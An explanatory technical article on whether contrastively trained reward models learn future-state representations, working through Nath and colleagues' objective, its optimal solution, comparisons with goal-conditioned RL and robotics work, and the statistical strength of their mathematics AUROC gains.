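# Whether reward models can learn future-state representations that support steering language model generation

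## What a reward model does and what a future state of a text is

A reward model is a language model with an added output that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and then use the scores to pick good answers or to train a second language model to write them. An ordinary reward model learns to score whole answers, but many of the decisions people would like to use it for come while an answer is still being written, such as whether to abandon a solution that has gone wrong or which of two continuations to keep.

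In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), Nath, Slack and colleagues at Scale AI tried to build reward models for that situation. They changed the training so that the internal vector for an unfinished answer comes to resemble the vectors at later points of good answers. If the method works as they hoped, the vector at the 50th token holds information about the likely state of the text at the 200th, which can be used before the next 150 tokens are generated.

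### Building and training a reward model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes vectors (lists of numbers) in one layer after another, and the vector in the last hidden layer is the *representation* at that token. In the models of Nath and colleagues it has 4,096 entries. A model that writes text converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a small extra layer, the head, which converts it into one number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, gives the usual design with code. The head multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, and it does this at the last token of the answer, normally a marker that ends the text. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $h_T$ for the representation at the last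 token $T$, the score is

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_T + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, along with the language model underneath.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^w$ and a dispreferred one $y^l$. The preference can come from a human annotator. For mathematics, Nath and colleagues paired solutions that reach the right final answer with solutions that do not. The standard loss rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. This *preference ranking loss* is

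$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the model would assign the correct preference a probability of 0.18 and the loss would be 1.70, so training would strongly raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the loss has no term that makes scores comparable across prompts.

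The simplest use of the score is to rank several sampled answers to a prompt and keep the best one. The other main use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the objective as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the original model. Without such a penalty, the model could learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Nath and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training.

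### Text as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and at some point receives a reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to text. The *state* is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy*, the rule the agent uses to choose actions, is the language model, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The new state is the old text plus the chosen token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) uses the same scheme and gives the whole reward at the end, so every token gets zero except the last, which gets the score of the complete text.

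A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that an answer passes through from its first token to its last, and a *future state* is the same text at a later token. Text is an unusual environment for an agent. The number of possible actions is huge (Chaudhari and colleagues cite a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for the early Llama models), but only the choice of token is random, because appending a given token always has the same result. Every future state also begins with the entire present state, so the representations at two points in an answer may be similar because the points share text, not because the earlier representation predicts the later state.

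### The value of an unfinished answer

Nath and colleagues include a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at 68 dollars a dozen, 2 dozen small cupcakes at 80 and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at 55. The total is 204 + 160 + 330 = 694 dollars. A solution might list the prices and quantities correctly, then compute the cost of the doughnuts as 68 × 12 because there are twelve in a dozen. (The faulty solution in the paper multiplies the price per dozen by a quantity named doughnuts per dozen.) The total will then be wrong even if the solution makes no further mistakes.

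How good is this solution at the moment when the model has written "68 ×" and nothing further? The *value function* answers by averaging over the ways the text may continue:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(x,y) \mid s\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\pi$ the language model that will write the rest, and $R(x,y)$ the reward of the finished answer. If $R$ is 1 for a correct total and 0 otherwise, the value is the chance that the solution ends up correct. One can estimate it by letting the model finish the same text several times. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives an example in which two of three completions of a half-finished solution are correct, so the estimate is 0.67. Three samples give only a coarse estimate, and a finer one requires more completions. *TPPO* (2026) also samples continuations, from chosen points along a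 response, to estimate what PPO's critic, its learned value function, is supposed to output.

The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected final reward if, in state $s$, the next token is $a$ and the model then continues as usual. In the bakery example, with invented numbers, the model follows "68 ×" with 3 with probability 0.75 and with 12 with probability 0.25. Of the continuations after 3, 90% reach 694, compared with 10% of those after 12, where a later line occasionally corrects the mistake. So $Q(s,3) = 0.9$ and $Q(s,12) = 0.1$, and the value before the choice is their weighted average, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Since an unfinished answer earns nothing and appending a token involves no chance, the Q-function of a token equals the value of the text with that token added. Writing "12" therefore lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.1. Anyone who could detect that drop as it happened could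 stop the solution there and save the rest of the computation.

The value depends on the writer as well as on the text. A model that habitually rechecks its arithmetic might recover from the "12" half the time, which would give the same faulty line a value of 0.5. A faultless opening to a very hard problem can still have a low value. Nikulkov (2026) notes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the expected final reward measures how the text will turn out after continuation, not the quality of what is already written. In most texts quality so far and expected outcome go together, so it is hard to tell a signal that predicts failure from one that only detects an error already present.

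Nath and colleagues aim at a variant, the *goal-conditioned Q-function*, which takes a goal as a further input. They adapt it from Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, who studied agents that must reach a specified state. There the reward for a goal $g$ is proportional to the probability of arriving at it on the next step:

$$r_g(s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s_{t+1}=g \mid s_t,a_t),$$

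$$Q_g^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, r_g(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later arrivals count for less. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this sum equals the probability that the agent is at the goal $g$ at a random moment after the action, with earlier moments more likely to be chosen.

For text, the goal should be a class of endings, such as Nath and colleagues' examples of a correct solution and a helpful response. Any exact wording is so improbable that its Q-function would be close to zero even from an excellent start. Ignoring the discount, the values in the bakery example are still 0.9 and 0.1 when the goal is "ends in 694", but 3 and 12 might have equal values if the goal were "uses Python code". The goal-conditioned form is attractive because one trained function could serve many purposes,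 with the goal supplied afterwards.

### What the usual loss leaves untrained

The head of an ordinary reward model can turn the vector at any token into a number, and that number depends only on the text up to that point. But the preference ranking loss contains only the number at the last token, so the earlier numbers are not directly trained to act as values. As Nikulkov describes, standard practice discards them. The last-layer vectors at earlier tokens do not feed into the final score, since the final token draws on the layers below. Training changes these vectors only because all positions share the same weights.

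Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model minimising this loss on full answers can assign any value to partial ones. Their example is a model that gives every partial answer a score of zero and every full answer its proper score. It fits the training data as well as any other model, but its scores would have no influence on token-by-token generation until the last token.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, and trained networks may behave differently. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence that they do. On 50 prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, it reports that one ordinary reward model's scores for partial answers correlated with its scores for the finished ones, more strongly as the text went on. Some of that increase is inevitable, since the partial answer gradually becomes the finished one. Larger measurements on half-finished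 answers are less favorable to ordinary reward models.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues apply the ranking loss at every length, treating the opening of the winning answer as better than the opening of the losing one. But according to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), a dataset usually contains only one or a few continuations of any given opening, so an opening that could lead to the best possible answer may get a low score because the data happen to continue it badly. Nath and colleagues instead leave the ranking loss at the last token and add a contrastive objective, a second loss that acts directly on the representations.

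### Cosine similarity and AUROC

Representations can be compared by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

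Nath and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the representation at a token and a *goal state*, and call the result a Q-value. In the mathematics experiments, the goal state is the average of the final-token representations of all preferred answers in the training data. *Goal similarity* is a safer name, because a cosine of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of success, and experiments have to establish whether the score behaves like a Q-function at all.

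*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. If three correct answers score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two incorrect ones score 0.9 and −0.5, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six correct–incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

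In their main test, Nath and colleagues score one answer per problem, which the language model produces by always choosing its most probable next token. Each correct answer is therefore compared with incorrect answers to other problems, whereas the ranking loss compares only answers to the same problem. A reward model could raise its AUROC on this test partly by giving higher scores to answers to easy problems, since those answers are more often correct.

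### Three questions and three routes to steering

The question of whether reward models can learn future-state representations that support steering has three parts, and the answers can differ.

Good evidence that the representations carry information about later states would come from texts whose present quality differs from their forecast outcome, such as a solution that contains no error yet but is likely to fail. To test whether the representations improve scoring, it is enough to train two reward models on the same data, one with the contrastive objective and one without, and compare them. A better score would not show that the model forecasts, since an extra loss at many points in the text might help simply by supplying more to learn from. The representations could also help steer generation, that is, change what a language model outputs towards a chosen property, without any forecasting.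 For example, discarding solutions that already contain a mistake is useful even if the signal carries no information about what follows the mistake.

Nath and colleagues try three methods of steering. The first samples many solutions and discards those whose goal similarity falls too low along the way. The second is guided decoding, in which the language model proposes several next pieces of text and an added score helps decide which to keep. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version that samples several blocks of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the block with the highest estimated value and repeats until the answer is complete. Neither discarding nor guided decoding changes the language model's weights, so one can change the goal from one request to the next, but each request takes extra computation. The third method trains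 the language model by PPO, which adds no computation when the model is later used but fixes the change in its weights. The reward in the PPO experiment is the ordinary score from the head, and goal similarity is not used directly.

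## How the training objective works and what it estimates

Eysenbach and colleagues estimated a goal-conditioned Q-function by training a classifier. The classifier receives a state, an action and a second state, and predicts whether the second state came later on the same trajectory or from elsewhere in the data. A classifier that does this well has learned which future states each action makes more likely, which is the same information a goal-conditioned Q-function contains. The method needs no labels because the recorded trajectories already show which states followed which.

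Nath and colleagues adapted this task for reward models by changing which states the network compares and how it compares them. They describe the result as an approximate Q-function, but the formulas suggest that the best solution to their version does something narrower, mainly separating texts that belong to good answers from texts that belong to bad ones.

### Telling real futures from random ones

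Eysenbach and colleagues train on recorded trajectories, for example of a simulated robot arm. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the algorithm draws two other states, a positive example $g^+$ and a negative example $g^-$. The positive example is a state a random number of steps later on the same trajectory. The probability of drawing a given number of steps is multiplied by $\gamma$ with each extra step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the next state is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as the state 150 steps ahead. The algorithm draws the negative example in the same way but from a random starting point, so $g^-$ is typical of the data as a whole.

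One neural network, $\phi$, turns the state and action into a vector, and another, $\psi$, does the same for the candidate future. The *critic* multiplies the corresponding entries of the two vectors and adds up the products:

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g).$$

This score can be any number, positive or negative. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(f(s,a,g^+)) + \log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big)\big].$$

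The first term rewards a high score for the real future and the second a low score for the random state.

To find the best possible critic, fix $s$ and $a$ and consider one candidate $g$. It turns up as a positive example with probability $p(g \mid s,a)$ and as a negative example with probability $p(g)$, so it contributes

$$p(g \mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f) + p(g)\,\log(1-\sigma(f))$$

to the total. The derivative with respect to $f$ is $p(g \mid s,a)(1-\sigma(f)) - p(g)\,\sigma(f)$. Setting it to zero gives

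$$\sigma(f^*) = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a)+p(g)}, \qquad f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

The numerator equals the goal-conditioned Q-function, so the exponential of the best critic is the Q-function divided by $p(g)$.

Choosing an action doesn't require knowing $p(g)$, since it is the same for every action. Suppose the probability of reaching some goal is 0.6 after one action, 0.1 after another, and 0.2 on average over the data. The best critic gives the first action a score of log 3, or 1.10, and the second log 0.5, or −0.69. Exponentiating the scores gives 3 and 0.5, whose ratio of 6 is also the ratio of the original probabilities. Scores for different goals can't be compared this way because $p(g)$ varies between goals. If two goals are equally likely after an action, the one that is rarer in the data gets the higher score.

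The critic estimates the Q-function of the policy that produced the data. Eysenbach and colleagues pool trajectories from attempts at many goals, so $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the chance of reaching $g$ when the agent behaves as it did on average across those attempts, not when it tries to reach $g$. Their full algorithm therefore alternates between training the critic, changing the agent to prefer actions the critic scores highly, and collecting new trajectories. Their proof that one round improves the agent assumes a finite table of states and actions, a perfect critic, and a filter on the training examples, but their main experiments omit the filter.

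In simulation, the method was the only one tested that learned to move an object from one bin to another, the hardest of the arm tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried it on a fixed dataset, without collecting new trajectories, which is closer to a reward model's situation. With an added term that made the agent imitate the recorded actions, the method beat all the others on five of six maze tasks.

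### Adapting the task to preference pairs

Nath and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) start from a language model that already follows instructions. For mathematics, they use a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama that solves problems with the help of Python code. The training set contains 257,584 pairs of solutions to 12,518 problems, or about 21 pairs per problem. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by another model, Mixtral-8x7B. Training goes through the pairs once.

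Appending a token fully determines the next state of a text, so a single vector $h_t$ can represent both the state-action pair and the state that results. Nath and colleagues use one network for both roles, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues used two. For each training pair, with a preferred answer of $T$ tokens and a dispreferred answer of $T'$ tokens, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw two positions $i<j$ in the preferred answer. Their representations, $h_i^w$ and $h_j^w$, are the positive pair.
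2. Draw a position $m$ anywhere in the preferred answer and a position $n$ anywhere in the dispreferred one. Their representations, $h_m^w$ and $h_n^l$, are the negative pair. The draw of $m$ is independent of the draw of $i$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair and pass it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$.
4. Average the resulting loss over a batch of 64 training pairs and add it, with weight $\lambda$, to the preference ranking loss.

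In the training procedure, one member of each negative pair always comes from the preferred answer, so the loss never compares two points in the same dispreferred answer. The abstract's wording, which refers to decreasing the similarity along dispreferred trajectories, could suggest that both members come from the dispreferred answer.

For one training pair, the joint loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big) - \lambda\Big[\log\sigma\big(\cos(h_i^w,h_j^w)\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(\cos(h_m^w,h_n^l))\big)\Big].$$

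The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ corrects the paper's printed formula, which adds the bracket to the ranking loss. The bracket is a log-likelihood, which should be maximised, so minimising the printed formula would push the points of a good answer apart and pull good and bad answers together. The paper describes the opposite aim, to maximise the similarity of positive pairs and minimise that of negative pairs, so the printed sign is most likely an error.

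Nath and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for $\lambda$ and kept 0.5, which gave the most stable training. They used the same weight for a second reward model, trained on 169,352 pairs of dialogue answers. The extra loss needs no further annotation, because the preference labels also determine the pairs it uses. They also tested other ways of sampling the positions, and those comparisons are relevant to whether the representations predict anything.

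### One training pair in numbers

In the bakery problem, the preferred solution computes 68 × 3 and the dispreferred one computes 68 × 12. If $i$ falls on the "3" and $j$ on the final total of the preferred solution, their representations might have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, and the loss for this positive pair is −log σ(0.6), or about 0.44.

For the negative pair, suppose $m$ falls on the line about cupcakes in the good solution and $n$ on the "12" in the faulty one, with a similarity of 0.4. The two vectors should point in different directions, but they don't yet. The sigmoid of 0.4 is 0.60, so the correct label has a probability of 0.40 and the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.91. Adding the positive pair's loss gives 1.35, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives 0.68. If the solutions also score 2.0 and 0.5, as in the earlier example of the ranking loss, the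 ranking loss is 0.20 and the total is 0.88.

Training then changes the weights in proportion to how fast the loss changes with similarity. That rate is 0.35 for the positive pair and 0.60 for the negative pair, so training pushes the faulty "12" away from the good solution about 1.7 times as strongly as it pulls the "3" towards the correct total.

The ranking loss can fall almost to zero once the model scores the right answer far above the wrong one. The contrastive loss is at least 0.31 per pair, a minimum it reaches only when the similarities are exactly 1 and −1. Training can therefore keep changing the representations of a model that already ranks every pair correctly, until the similarities reach those values.

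Both losses shape the same representation. The contrastive loss pulls the vectors at earlier points of a good answer towards the direction of the later ones, so a linear head tends to give those earlier points higher scores as well. In a 200-token answer, the last token belongs to only 1% of the possible positive pairs, so most of the contrastive loss's influence on the final score has to come through the weights that all positions share.

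### What the best solution looks like

The consequences below follow from the formulas. Nath and colleagues do not report them as findings, and a trained network may not reach the optimum.

The choice of negative examples changes the most. Eysenbach and colleagues draw negatives from the same pool of states as positives, so only the connection between the two states can tell them apart. Nath and colleagues draw positives from good answers and negatives from bad ones. Write $p_w(g \mid s)$ for the chance that $g$ is the later point when $s$ is the earlier one, $p_w(g)$ for the chance of $g$ as a later point of preferred answers to the same prompt in general, and $p_l(g)$ for its chance in dispreferred answers. If one ignores small differences in how the positions are spread, the same derivation as before gives

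$$f^*(s,g) = \log\frac{p_w(g \mid s)}{p_l(g)} = \log\frac{p_w(g \mid s)}{p_w(g)} + \log\frac{p_w(g)}{p_l(g)}.$$

Like the original critic, the first term on the right measures whether $g$ follows from $s$ in particular. The second term does not contain $s$ and measures whether $g$ is more typical of good answers than of bad ones.

A network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss by encoding only whether a state comes from a preferred or a dispreferred answer. If all states from preferred answers had vectors in one direction and all states from dispreferred answers had vectors in the opposite direction, every positive pair would have similarity 1 and every negative pair would have similarity −1. These vectors would contain no information about which later state follows which earlier one. In the task of Eysenbach and colleagues, a network that sorted states only into good and bad would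 do badly, because it could not distinguish the real future state from a random state in another good trajectory.

This solution would still involve a kind of forecast, because the network would have to predict, before the first mistake, whether the answer will go wrong. The objective therefore rewards information about how the answer will turn out, but it does little to encourage a representation of what the later text will contain.

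Both positions used as the present state, $i$ and $m$, come from the preferred answer. No training example starts from an unfinished bad answer and takes a good ending as the goal, although catching a failing solution requires that comparison. With two separate encoders, as in the original method, the score for such a comparison would be largely untrained.

The single encoder fills this gap because cosine similarity is symmetric. When the loss pushes apart the vectors for a point in a bad answer and a point in a good one, the effect is the same whichever point is treated as the present and whichever as the goal. Unfinished bad answers therefore end up far from good states, including good endings.

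Symmetry is also a drawback when a change can happen in only one direction. An intact cup can break, for example, but a broken cup does not become intact again. With two encoders, the score for going from intact to broken can be high while the score for the reverse is low. With one encoder and cosine similarity, the two scores are equal, so a high similarity does not show whether a text leads to a state or comes after it. A solution that has already stated the right total and then gone off track could score as close to the goal as one that is about to state it.

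### What a similarity of zero means

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the network's output after the sigmoid stays between 0.27 and 0.73, which corresponds to odds of at most 2.7 to 1 in either direction. The best available similarity is therefore 1 whether a state is 10 times or 1,000 times as common in good answers as in bad ones.

One can work out where an unfinished text should lie if training has already placed the clearly good states in one direction and the clearly bad ones in the opposite direction. Let $a$ be the share of preferred answers among the training answers that begin with this text, and let $c$ be the similarity of its vector to the good direction. Each training pair uses four points. Three of them, $i$, $j$ and $m$, come from the preferred answer, and one, $n$, comes from the dispreferred answer. A text that turns up at $i$ or $j$ is attracted to good states,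 and at $m$ the loss repels it from bad states, which amounts to the same thing here. Only at $n$ does the loss push it away from the good direction. For answers of equal length, the loss is proportional to

$$-3a\log\sigma(c) - (1-a)\log(1-\sigma(c)),$$

and the best similarity is

$$c = \log\frac{3a}{1-a},$$

cut off at −1 and 1.

| Share of preferred answers among those that begin with the text | Value without the cut-off | Best similarity |
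|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | −1 |
| 15% | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.30 | 1 |

A text therefore scores zero when a quarter of the training answers that begin with it are preferred, not half. It gets the maximum score when about 48% or more are preferred.

In the bakery example, 70% of all solutions were correct, and the chance of a correct solution was 90% after "3" and 10% after "12". The training set, however, contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. All of them contain "68 ×", so the share of correct solutions at that point is 50% and the best similarity is 1. After "12", the share is about 5%, because 3.6% of correct solutions and 75% of incorrect ones contain that step, and the best similarity is −1. After "3", the share rises to 79%, but the similarity is already at its maximum. An ideal network's similarity would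 therefore fall sharply at the mistake and stay at 1 after the correct step, although the correct step raises the value of the text from 0.7 to 0.9.

In the example that Nath and colleagues print for this problem, the similarity falls at the faulty multiplication. Scale AI's *aligning chatbots*, the company's own account of the work, describes the similarity as the expected correctness of the solution after each token. A sudden drop is consistent with that description, but the derivation supports a weaker one, because even an ideal network would give the same similarity to a text with even odds of success and to one that almost always succeeds.

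The share $a$ also depends on the other answers to the same problem. Every problem contributes as many preferred as dispreferred answers, so $a$ is 50% at the beginning of an answer to either a very hard problem or an easy one, although the values of the two beginnings differ. The contrastive objective depends on whether the text so far has made a good result more or less likely than it was at the start.

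The shares describe answers by Mixtral-8x7B, but Nath and colleagues later apply the similarity to solutions from their CodeLlama model, which may recover from mistakes more or less often than Mixtral does. The original method handles this by collecting new trajectories as the agent changes, whereas Nath and colleagues train their reward model once, on fixed data.

### The goal state used after training

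During training, the goal for a point in an answer is a later point of that same answer. When someone uses the model on a new, unfinished answer, no later point exists yet, so Nath and colleagues substitute the averaged goal state, which they compute from the $N$ preferred training answers with the finished reward model:

$$h_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y^w)} h_T(x,y^w).$$

For mathematics, the goal vector $h_g$ is an average of 257,584 vectors. For dialogue, it is an average over a much smaller set of highly rated answers. The goal similarity at token $t$ is $\cos(h_t,h_g)$.

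The average covers thousands of different problems, so details specific to one problem, such as the total of 694 dollars, largely cancel out, leaving what the endings of good solutions have in common. A goal averaged this way can contain hardly any information about which particular state will follow the present one. If goal similarity works, it has to work through the general difference between good and bad answers.

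The contrastive loss does not guarantee that such a general difference exists. It compares only answers to the same problem, and it would be just as low if each problem had its own pair of opposite directions for good and bad. The average of all those good directions would then be close to useless as a goal. The ranking loss pushes somewhat towards a common direction, because the head has to score good endings above bad ones using the same weights for every problem. The two losses may therefore depend on each other more than one would expect from simply adding them together.

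Nath and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two kinds of goal, observe that the method generalises despite it, and suggest more precise goal states as future work. The average could also mislead because all its vectors come from finished answers, so a text might be similar to it partly because it is nearly complete. The experiments on discarding solutions address how the choice of goal state affects results.

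### Information about progress

The discount $\gamma$ makes the original critic score states close to the goal higher than distant ones. Nath and colleagues use no discount, so from a given position $i$, the next token and the last token of the answer are equally likely to be chosen as $j$.

This may matter little for text, since a correct solution is no better for arriving 50 tokens sooner. How much the objective still captures about distance depends on how the two positions are sampled, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the procedure draws two positions and keeps them in order. If all answers have 200 tokens, any ordered pair is then about twice as likely to be a positive pair as a negative one, wherever the two positions lie, and the network learns nothing about distance. In the appendix, the procedure draws $i$ first and then $j$ from the tokens after it. The ratio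 is then $200/(200-i)$, which is 2 at the middle of the answer and 20 at ten tokens before the end, so a partial answer would score higher simply for being closer to its end. The limits on the cosine would remove most of that difference.

In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately train a robotics model to represent progress, using a contrastive objective. The model has 4 billion parameters and controls a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. The instruction, for example to put two shoes into a box, serves as the goal. It is the same at every moment of a demonstration, much as the averaged goal state is the same at every token of an answer.

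Their contrastive objective has two parts. In the first, the model gets one moment of a demonstration and must pick the right instruction from those in the batch. Each moment has the weight $\gamma^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left, so moments near the end count for more. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the weight changes the size of each gradient but not its direction, and the loss drives all moments of a task towards the same similarity with the instruction. On its own, this part teaches the model to identify the task but very little about how far the task has progressed.

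The second part works in reverse. The model gets the instruction and has to divide a total probability of 1 among the moments in the batch. The target for each moment of the right task is proportional to $\gamma^{T-t}$, and at the optimum

$$\phi(s_t,a_t)\cdot\psi(\text{instruction}) = (T-t)\log\gamma + C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $t$. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.995, so a moment 200 steps before the end should score 1.0 lower than the end itself. The objective of Nath and colleagues is closer to the first part. It pulls together points of a good answer without any target that depends on how much of the answer is left.

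The robotics model also avoids two other limits of the reward model. It computes the vector for state and action without using the instruction, and the vector for the instruction from the instruction alone, so the two roles stay separate even though they share a network. Its vectors have equal length, which makes the comparison a cosine. The model then multiplies this cosine by a learned scale, so the result can exceed 1. It also uses roughly 2,000 negative examples per comparison, while Nath and colleagues use one.

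To see whether the score follows progress, Zhang and colleagues plotted it for a demonstration of the shoe task that the model had not seen. It rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 as the lid was closing, with several dips. For a false instruction that named a soy sauce bottle and a paper cup instead of the shoes, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. These low scores are weaker evidence of a link with progress than the rise under the correct instruction, because neither object was in the scene, and a model that merely matched words to visible things would also give low scores. But the rise comes from a single demonstration, and a shoe already in the box is visible to the camera.

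Zhang and colleagues interpret the score as the logarithm of a discounted probability of reaching the goal, and they write that it contains more information than the number of steps left. But their proof assumes demonstrations by an expert who always succeeds, in which case the Q-function is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-t}$ and depends only on the number of steps left. Their objective also uses no failed attempts, whereas the contrastive reward model gets its information mainly from dispreferred answers.

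Removing the contrastive objective from the robot's training, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average success rate from 98.4% to 97.8% on a standard set of simulated tasks. The drop was larger on tests that differed from the training conditions, from 81.4% to 76.5% when cameras, lighting or starting positions changed, and from 58.8% to 53.8% on a set that included rearranged objects and new instructions. The robot does not use the score to choose its movements, so the benefit must come from better representations. The comparison removed both parts of the objective together, so it does not show whether the gain came from learning about progress or learning to identify the task.

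## Accuracy gains on mathematics and helpfulness tests

Nath and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the same data, one with the ranking loss alone and one with the contrastive loss added. The contrastive version was better at separating correct from incorrect mathematics solutions, and it agreed with human preferences in dialogue slightly more often. Both results were measured with the reward head's ordinary score, not goal similarity. They show that the extra loss makes the reward model's scores more accurate, but they don't show why, and training changes that don't involve distant future states have produced gains of similar size.

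### Seven mathematics tests

Both mathematics models start from the same CodeLlama model, already tuned on OpenMathInstruct-1. That dataset contains 1.8 million solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The 257,584 training pairs also come from it.

For each test problem, the tuned CodeLlama wrote one answer, and both reward models scored it. The GSM8K and MATH test problems are new but of the same kind as the training problems. GSM-Hard repeats the GSM8K test problems with larger numbers, and the other four sets contain word problems from other sources. The first three columns of numbers below are AUROC values, and the last is the share of wrongly ordered pairs that the contrastive loss removes.

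| Test set | Ranking loss only | With contrastive loss | Gain | Fewer misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.047 | 24% |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.090 | 24% |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.029 | 19% |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.013 | 6% |
| Asdiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 15% |
| mawps | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.044 | 20% |
| svamp | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.080 | 33% |

An AUROC gain of 0.09 on MATH means that, in 100 random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the contrastive model scores the correct answer higher in about 71, compared with about 62 for the ordinary model. Even the contrastive model still misorders about 29 pairs, so it is weak at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to competition mathematics problems. On GSM8K the AUROC gain is half as large, but the ordinary model misorders fewer pairs there, and the contrastive loss removes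 the same share of those errors.

AUROC can rise without any improvement in how a model ranks answers to the same problem. Suppose a model scores the correct and incorrect answers to one problem 5.0 and 3.5, and those to another problem 2.0 and 0.5. It ranks both pairs correctly, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because the second problem's correct answer scores below the first problem's incorrect one. The contrastive loss might reduce such offsets between problems if it makes the representations of good answers to different problems point in a similar direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answer the contrastive model scored highest among 50 answers to the same problem was also correct more often.

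### Sampling error and training runs

A standard formula approximates the sampling error of an AUROC from the AUROC's value and the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. *CARFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, reports that the GSM8K test set contains 1,319 problems and the svamp test set 1,000. The tuned CodeLlama solves 75.9% of the GSM8K problems and 79.6% of the svamp problems, which leaves 318 and 204 incorrect answers.

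Assuming the two reward models' results are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0.02 to 0.08 on GSM8K, 0.04 to 0.12 on SVAMP, and 0.07 to 0.11 on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems. These three gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

The smaller gains are less certain. With only 222 problems in algebra222, the standard error of the difference is about 0.033, which is larger than the gain. The standard error also exceeds the gain on GSM-Hard. Both models scored the same answers, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller. Nath and colleagues describe all their results as statistically significant, but on this rough estimate the gains on these two sets could be zero.

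These intervals don't account for the randomness of training. Different random seeds produce different reward models, and the paper lists only one seed, 42, for the mathematics models. Its other experiments suggest that the variation may be considerable. Two variants of the method, which took some or all of their sampled points from the last tenth of the answers, had AUROCs of 0.729 and 0.831 on mawps, on either side of the ordinary model's 0.775. Only 6.5% of the mawps answers are wrong, so a few answers can change the AUROC substantially.

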